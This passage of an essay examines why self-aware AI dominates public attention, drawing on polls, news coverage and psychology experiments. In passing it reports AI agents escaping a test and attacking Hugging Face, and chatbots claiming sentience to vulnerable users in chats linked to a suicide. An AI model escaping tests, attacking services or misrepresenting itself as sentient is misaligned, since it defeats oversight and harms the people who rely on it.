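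The LaMDA story didn't make AI a constant subject in the news, even though it had what ordinary AI news lacks: a machine that pleaded for its life, a man who believed it and a powerful company that disagreed. The ten newspapers in Sanguinetti and Palomo's sample averaged fewer than five AI headlines each a month during the study's first six months, which began ten days before the *Post* article. The search would have missed headlines that mentioned only a "chatbot", so the true number is somewhat higher. ChatGPT, which made no comparable plea, had a far larger effect on coverage than LaMDA.

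Public curiosity seems to have faded as well. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) concludes from Google search data that AI consciousness received little attention compared with discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and copyright.

Smaller bursts of coverage have followed. The headline of the New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* (2026) again came from an insider, this time the head of the company. The poll mentioned beneath it found that 79 per cent of Americans want the government to regulate AI, which is a separate question from consciousness. In December a survey organisation announced that people had become more worried about AI and less concerned for its welfare. Gault (2026), reporting the results for the technology site 404 Media in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*,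 moved sentient AI to the front of the headline. In both cases a reader who skimmed the headlines would think machine consciousness was a bigger part of the news than it was.

### Explaining the declarations of 2026

When executives announced that the singularity had begun, reporters had to explain the word to readers. Some mentioned self-aware machines in their explanations, though usually only in passing.

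TechSpot (2026) defined the singularity as the point when AI becomes smarter than people and change becomes too fast to predict or control. Its writer joked that since "we're not currently worshiping our machine overlords", the payments company Stripe must have meant something else by the term. The rest of the article covers new firms, an acquisition and Stripe's revenue, and the writer concludes that "this singularity is all about money". The joke depends on readers knowing the picture of machines taking over, but the writer uses it to show what Stripe did not mean.

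In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez began with a similar definition, AI that surpasses humans. Brian Jackson, the analyst he interviewed, set a more demanding test: the AI must choose its own goals and sustain itself. An unconscious machine could pass that test, but the test resembles a film plot much more than anything Altman had said. An economist would have asked about growth instead, and an AI researcher about the speed of research.

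Sanders wrote in *Newsweek* in December that recursive self-improvement might cause an intelligence explosion in which AI outpaces people and "develops a need for self-preservation", creating a superintelligence. The word order makes the need look like a stage on the way to superintelligence, whereas Omohundro's chess robot develops it simply because it has a goal. Sanders doesn't explain where the need comes from, so readers who have seen *The Terminator* will probably supply their own explanation. But the phrase takes up only half a sentence, and most of the article is about a cure for the common cold, nanobots, weaknesses in encryption and start-ups with two or three founders and a fleet of AI agents.

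Three articles cannot show how common such remarks are, especially since the articles are notable because they mention a self-aware machine. None of the writers reported that a machine had become conscious, and none treated consciousness as the main question. The self-aware machine appeared as a joke, as a test that AI had failed, and as an unexplained detail.

### Who thinks AI is sentient

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds, has surveyed Americans about sentient AI since 2021. The survey, called AIMS, defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Respondents then say whether they think any existing robots or AI systems are sentient.

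| Survey | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | – | – |
| 2023 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| 2026 | 17% | – | – |

These figures come from four reports. The Sentience Institute reported the 2021 results, Anthis and colleagues reported the 2023 results, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported the 2024 results in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The fourth report is the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which appeared on 7 December. With 1,099 respondents, the 2024 survey has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the figures show no sign of change in five years.

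This is surprising because those years included the LaMDA affair, the arrival of ChatGPT and large improvements in AI. If people judged sentience by how cleverly a machine talks, the share should have risen steeply. The LaMDA affair may have persuaded some people who then changed their minds before the next survey. The institute did find that more people thought AI had emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but the number had fallen back by 2026.

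It is less clear how many of the 17 per cent hold a considered belief. Some people tick "yes" carelessly, and others may have had a looser idea of sentience than the definition given. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 volunteers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Only 11 per cent said sentient AI existed, and 64 per cent said it did not. Among these volunteers, 64 per cent had talked to an AI system, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample. Familiarity with AI may therefore make people more sceptical, although the two groups also differed in education, religion and politics.

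*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* cautions that an earlier survey by the institute, on factory farming, failed to replicate. The exact percentage therefore deserves less trust than the general result, which is that a minority of Americans think sentient AI already exists and more than twice as many are unsure.

Many more people have firm views about what should happen if sentient machines could exist. In 2026, 69 per cent supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 85 per cent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. The share who thought sentient AI would deserve respect fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 64 per cent in 2026. In earlier rounds, the institute left people with no opinion out of its percentages. If it did so again, the 69 per cent somewhat overstates public support for a ban. The question also raises the idea of a sentient machine, so the answers can't show how often people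 think about one unprompted.

### What people worry about

A better test is to let people answer in their own words. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center asked American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent. Only 8 per cent gave an answer that Pew classed as "robots and sci-fi", and 7 per cent named AI-made images and videos. In the same survey, 48 per cent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in December 2022. Daily contact with chatbots and steady news about them have apparently made most people less likely to think of film robots first.

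Jobs are a recurring concern in polls about the effects of AI. In a poll for *The Economist* on 13–16 February, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that 58 per cent trusted AI little or not at all. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 May and found that most Americans in both younger and older groups expected fewer jobs. By September, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about work, and they wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

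Other worries are about what AI does to people rather than what it might become. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey by Elon University in North Carolina, taken on 14–18 May, in which 69 per cent of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Respondents also had to choose between two statements about a future in which AI does most tasks. Sixty-four per cent chose the statement that AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life", and 36 per cent chose the statement that people would find greater purpose. A choice between two extremes makes opinion look more divided than it is, because people who expect little change have no option that fits their view.

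Majorities in Pew's February survey thought that AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. On 9 December, Park (2026) reported in Pew's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that concern about the pace had grown, and that young adults were driving a rise in worries about the environment and education.

These polls use different questions, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking, and none directly compares worry about a conscious machine with worry about losing a job. People can also fear a machine that escapes control without caring whether it is conscious. But the most common worries are close to those of economists and of the writers who expect people to lose influence gradually. If the public were preoccupied with machines becoming conscious, we would expect people to mention it more often.

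### How far the premise holds

The claim that self-aware AI gets the most attention is largely true of fiction, if "self-aware" means having a mind. Most fictional AI systems have one, but few stories show an AI becoming self-aware.

The text of leading newspapers mostly doesn't present AI as self-aware. Reporters write mainly about companies, jobs and society, and fewer than one in ten articles about language models explicitly attribute a mental state to a model. Pictures, social media and television may present AI as self-aware more often, but the evidence there is thin or missing. Complaints about individual headlines are better supported than complaints about press coverage as a whole.

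Roughly one American in six thinks that sentient AI already exists. Most others disagree or don't know, and their stated worries are more practical. However, the Pew question was about AI in general. Someone who thinks of a chatbot when she hears "AI" might still think of Skynet when she hears "singularity", a word she may know only from films. TechSpot's writer evidently expected readers to make that connection, since the article didn't explain its joke about machine overlords.

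## Why the self-aware machine draws the most attention

Films give AI a mind largely because screenwriters need characters with motives. This doesn't explain why audiences accept such machines so readily, or why some people come to believe a real chatbot is conscious. Psychologists, philosophers and critics of the technology industry have offered other explanations, and experiments have tested parts of some of them.

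### Seeing minds in triangles

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and often described the large triangle as a bully. The shapes had no faces, so movement alone can be enough to make people see intentions.

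In a 2007 study of what people mean by a "mind", Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. "Experience" covered hunger, fear, pleasure and consciousness, while "agency" covered self-control, memory and planning. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, and God scored the opposite. People saw the robot as having some agency but hardly any experience. Other studies have found one dimension or three, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, but feeling and acting often appear as separate parts of a mind, much like sentience and autonomy.

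People also treat computers as social beings even when they know that computers are not. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when another one did, although they denied being polite to a machine. In the 1960s, users of the chatbot ELIZA, which followed simple rules to imitate a therapist, credited it with understanding. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, called this "powerful delusional thinking", as Peters (2026) recounts in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* A review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that people regularly attribute beliefs and goals to systems they admit have none, especially when the systems use language.

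These experiments explain how people can believe a machine has a mind on very little evidence, but they don't explain why AI in particular gets so much attention. People also see intentions in triangles and plead with printers, yet neither has been written about much. Something about AI must make people more interested in its supposed mind.

### Feeling and independence

One possible reason is that people expect a machine with feelings to act on its own, and vice versa. Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis tested this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, with four experiments on 2,702 American adults. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

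Every participant read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze enters the room, and Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind. In the sentient version, the breeze gives Corion intense pleasure. In the matching versions, Corion either couldn't turn itself on or felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and then made it work overtime. Finally, they rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general.

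The first experiment varied only autonomy. Participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated its capacity for feeling about 30 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who read about the dependent one. The second experiment varied only sentience, and participants rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy than the unfeeling one. So people inferred each property from the other, and the effect was somewhat larger when they inferred autonomy from sentience.

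In the last two experiments, participants were told about both properties, so some read about a Corion that was autonomous but not sentient, or sentient but not autonomous. They inferred much less about one property from the other, because they no longer had to guess. But sentience still raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience.

The results for perceived threat were different. The researchers measured threat by asking, for example, whether AI may harm future generations.

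| Experiment | Participants | What the descriptions varied | Autonomy raised perceived threat | Sentience raised perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Yes | – |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | – | Yes |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without the words "autonomous" and "sentient" | Yes, but barely | No |

In the first two experiments, each property raised perceived threat by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Sentience probably seemed threatening in the second experiment because participants assumed that a sentient Corion was also independent. When the text stated whether Corion was independent, sentience added no detectable threat. This explanation is promising but less secure than the main results, because the researchers had not registered the supporting analysis in advance.

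Describing Corion as sentient did far more to convince people that it had a mind than describing it as autonomous, and it made them more willing to say that AI deserves fair treatment. Averaged over all measures, the sentience description shifted answers by 0.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for autonomy. Neither description consistently changed support for banning advanced AI.

These findings suggest that fear alone doesn't explain why self-aware machines fascinate people. If it did, a machine that chose its own goals and felt nothing should be just as fascinating as one with feelings, and Omohundro's chess robot would be as famous as HAL. A machine's feelings seem to add sympathy rather than fear. A self-aware machine can therefore interest both people who fear it and people who pity it, and HAL evokes both reactions in *2001* when it says that it is afraid. But the researchers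 measured threat and sympathy, not interest, and people may react differently to a real system than to a made-up office assistant.

Two older experiments with imaginary humanoids also linked consciousness with free will. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 179 adults tended to attribute free will to a conscious humanoid but not to a non-conscious one. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, people attributed less consciousness to a humanoid when they read that its inputs allowed it to behave in only one way. This may be why reports of AI agents escaping from a test so easily lead to talk of machines becoming conscious.

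### Machines that say "I"

Participants had to imagine Corion, but anyone can talk to a chatbot, and chatbots call themselves "I". In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), first-person pronouns were far more common in a chatbot's replies than any other behaviour the researchers counted as a sign of personhood.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries spend about four minutes with a chatbot. Afterwards, 75 per cent rated it as conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, almost a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and more than a fifth the speed of the replies, while fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Most people will apparently call a chatbot conscious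 if asked about it in a questionnaire, without having thought much about it.

That 75 per cent is more than four times the share of Americans who told the Sentience Institute that sentient AI already exists. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys asked the question. The institute asked specifically about feelings and let people say they were not sure. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted a four as "conscious", which can also mean alert. Some surveys use an even looser standard, such as one in which 67 per cent of people thought ChatGPT might be conscious, according to Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*.

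Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "ChatGPT is conscious", and only some of them are beliefs. A user might be giving the answer that seems expected, showing loyalty to an online group of fans, or playing along as people do with a cartoon character. She might also treat the chatbot as conscious just in case, without believing that it is. Delusions that no evidence can shift are at the far end of the list. Surveys usually record all of these attitudes as the same answer.

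What a chatbot talks about also affects how conscious it seems. Kang and colleagues asked 123 South Korean adults to rate 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. The model generally seemed more conscious when it reflected on itself or expressed emotions, and less conscious when it displayed knowledge. An AI model that proves hundreds of theorems may therefore seem less conscious to people than one that says it is lonely. This would help explain why LaMDA, which talked about being afraid, persuaded a Google engineer in 2022 that it was conscious.

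In the same study, people thought AI consciousness was more likely if they knew more about language models and used them more often. The Sentience Institute's comparison of two groups of Americans had suggested the opposite. Both results are only correlations. Long conversations may persuade people that a chatbot is conscious, or people who already think so may enjoy talking to it more.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) had the same difficulty with much more worrying conversations. It analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by their conversations. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and much more often in longer conversations. Such claims may keep people talking, or may simply become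 more likely as a conversation goes on. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, so the percentage doesn't show how often chatbots make such claims in ordinary use.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, and they give mixed results:

- *A humanlike design.* In a second experiment with 2,400 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some of them a warm chatbot with a name, a casual style and varying response times. People found it more humanlike than a plain version, but no more conscious.
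- *The role of a companion.* In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), people watched short videos that presented language models in one of these three ways. The companion videos led them to credit the models with more mental capacities.
- *Human verbs.* Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly gave Americans different versions of the same articles. One version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most views about AI, such as who is responsible for the harm it does. The survey did not ask about consciousness.

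So presenting AI as a companion seems to matter more than a reporter's choice of verb. This makes newspapers, where explicit mental wording is uncommon, less of a concern than companies that sell AI companions. None of these experiments tested the effect of the word "I" alone.

### Who gains from the question

Quillette's *Tech Wants You to Believe that AI Is Conscious* (2025) accuses technology companies of "consciousness-washing", or using speculation about machine feelings to influence the public and head off regulation. Its main example is Anthropic, which hired a researcher on AI welfare, helped fund a paper arguing that AI companies should take the subject seriously, and included a chapter on "welfare" in a report about its own model. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also hired experts to study machine consciousness and welfare.

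These facts are compatible with sincere concern as well as with marketing. The charge is more convincing against firms that sell companion chatbots. Prism's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* points out that these firms have a financial reason to make users feel attached. Peters gives the example of Replika, whose makers advertise it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while a help page on their site states that it is not a sentient being. Peters calls this "strategic pretence", because the company can profit from the suggestion of sentience and withdraw it whenever somebody asks.

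Makers of ordinary business software may want their products to seem human too. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One, who worked for an emotional AI start-up, said chatbots without empathy were "garbage" and only made customers angry. Another called talk of AI "coworkers" more of "a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim.

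Claiming that an AI has a mind could also help its maker in court. Scientific American warns that if a product did harm, the company could say the product had decided for itself. Fernando (2026) likewise argues in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* that treating AI as a person benefits the companies that build it.

One reply is that most of the companies' revenue comes from businesses. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* argues that these customers want machines that work quickly and without breaks, not ones that might ask for holidays. This is a good reason to doubt that companies are trying to build conscious AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that some of them hint at it, because hinting is easy and doesn't change how the machine works.

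Another reply is that companies can also profit from denying that AI is conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has said that AI is not conscious and never will be. A commentary in Fortune (2025) calls this overconfident and self-serving, since a company whose products can't feel avoids hard questions about how it treats them. Critics can therefore find a commercial motive behind either position, but the motive doesn't show which one is true. Hinting that a product might be sentient is also risky for a company, because many Americans say they would support a ban on sentient AI.

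Commentators and news outlets also benefit from the subject, because headlines about conscious machines attract readers, as do articles that accuse companies of exploiting the idea. But Čapek wrote about rebellious robots in 1920, long before companies sold chatbots. Commerce has probably amplified an interest that already existed, though nobody has measured by how much.

### A machine that could be wronged

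The question may also get attention because it deserves it. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", the paper that Quillette criticises, was written by philosophers and AI welfare researchers, including David Chalmers. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or able to pursue goals robustly. If so, people could wrong them. Peters notes that most experts see little or no evidence that today's chatbots are conscious. The argument therefore depends on uncertainty about what developers will build next.

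The Corion experiments provide some support for this explanation, because a machine's feelings made people more concerned about how others treat it. Moral concern is a good reason to think about self-aware machines, but it probably isn't the main reason people do. If it were, people would presumably be at least as fascinated by pigs, whose capacity to suffer is in much less doubt. Self-aware machines may get more attention because people can imagine them taking over the world, which pigs are unlikely to do.

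The moral question may get more attention because it comes with a threat. One professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed raised both when he described the plan to invent something smarter and more powerful than people and then enslave it, adding sarcastically that this was "going to work out well".

### Which explanations have causal evidence

Experiments have shown that people see minds in simple moving shapes, that they infer independence from feeling and vice versa, and that they credit AI with more of a mind when someone presents it as a companion. Commercial motives and moral concern are plausible explanations for the self-aware machine's fame, but there is no comparable evidence for either.

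None of the experiments measured attention. A direct test would randomly offer readers one of two versions of a story about an AI system that takes over its company's research, one in which the system has feelings and one in which it doesn't, and record how many people opened the story, finished it and sent it to a friend. Until someone runs this test, people's habit of associating feelings with independence seems to be the best explanation. Unlike a general tendency to see minds in things, this habit explains why a self-aware machine draws more attention than a printer. It also explains why people imagine that a machine has become self-aware when they have only heard that it acts on its own.

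### Does the emphasis do harm?

Many critics think dramatic stories about AI draw attention away from more ordinary problems. Experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories, including the "Pinocchio story" of characters such as Data in *Star Trek*, distract the public from what the technology can do now. *WHO and artificial intelligence* describes similar criticism of talk about the singularity and conscious AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. For self-aware AI, the worry is that people will watch for a machine to become conscious while companies automate their jobs and criminals misuse systems that nobody considers conscious.

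The argument assumes that people have a limited supply of concern, so worrying more about one danger leaves less for the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption for stories about human extinction and other catastrophes. In three preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

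The headlines about catastrophe worked, in the sense that readers became more likely to think AI could cause one. If these stories also distracted people, ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. This is how those ratings differed from the control group's:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear after correcting for the number of tests |
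|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| They are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| They are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| They would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| They would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven differences suggests distraction, and it did not reappear when the researchers repeated the question with a larger group. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

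This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, but it does not settle the matter for self-aware machines, because Hoes and Gilardi did not test stories about them. Their participants also read a few headlines once, whereas people absorb films and news over decades. And although a person can rate every danger highly, a newspaper's front page, a parliament's timetable and a research budget all have limited room, so a distracting story could take space from other dangers without changing anyone's opinion. In the newspaper text that researchers have counted, at least, conscious machines have not displaced coverage of business and social effects.

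Campaigners have struggled to hold the public's attention with catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, but that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Some people who believe a chatbot has feelings also come to serious harm. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots' claims to be sentient or a person tended to appear near expressions of love or friendship. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The logs are not enough to determine how much the belief in AI sentience contributed to the death, or how common such cases are among chatbot users, many of whom have no difficulty.

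Stories of awakening could also give people false reassurance. Like warnings about extinction, they suggest that AI may be dangerous, but they also imply that the danger begins when a machine wakes up, which may never happen. Someone who accepts such a story could dismiss the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because no machine had woken up, even though the agents did not need to wake up to carry it out. No experiment has yet tested whether people reason this way.

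It may be difficult to warn people about AI without encouraging them to imagine that it has a mind. Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of participants articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. These readers became more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. When they then described an ordinary conversation between a person and a chatbot, they also used more human terms for the chatbot than they had before.
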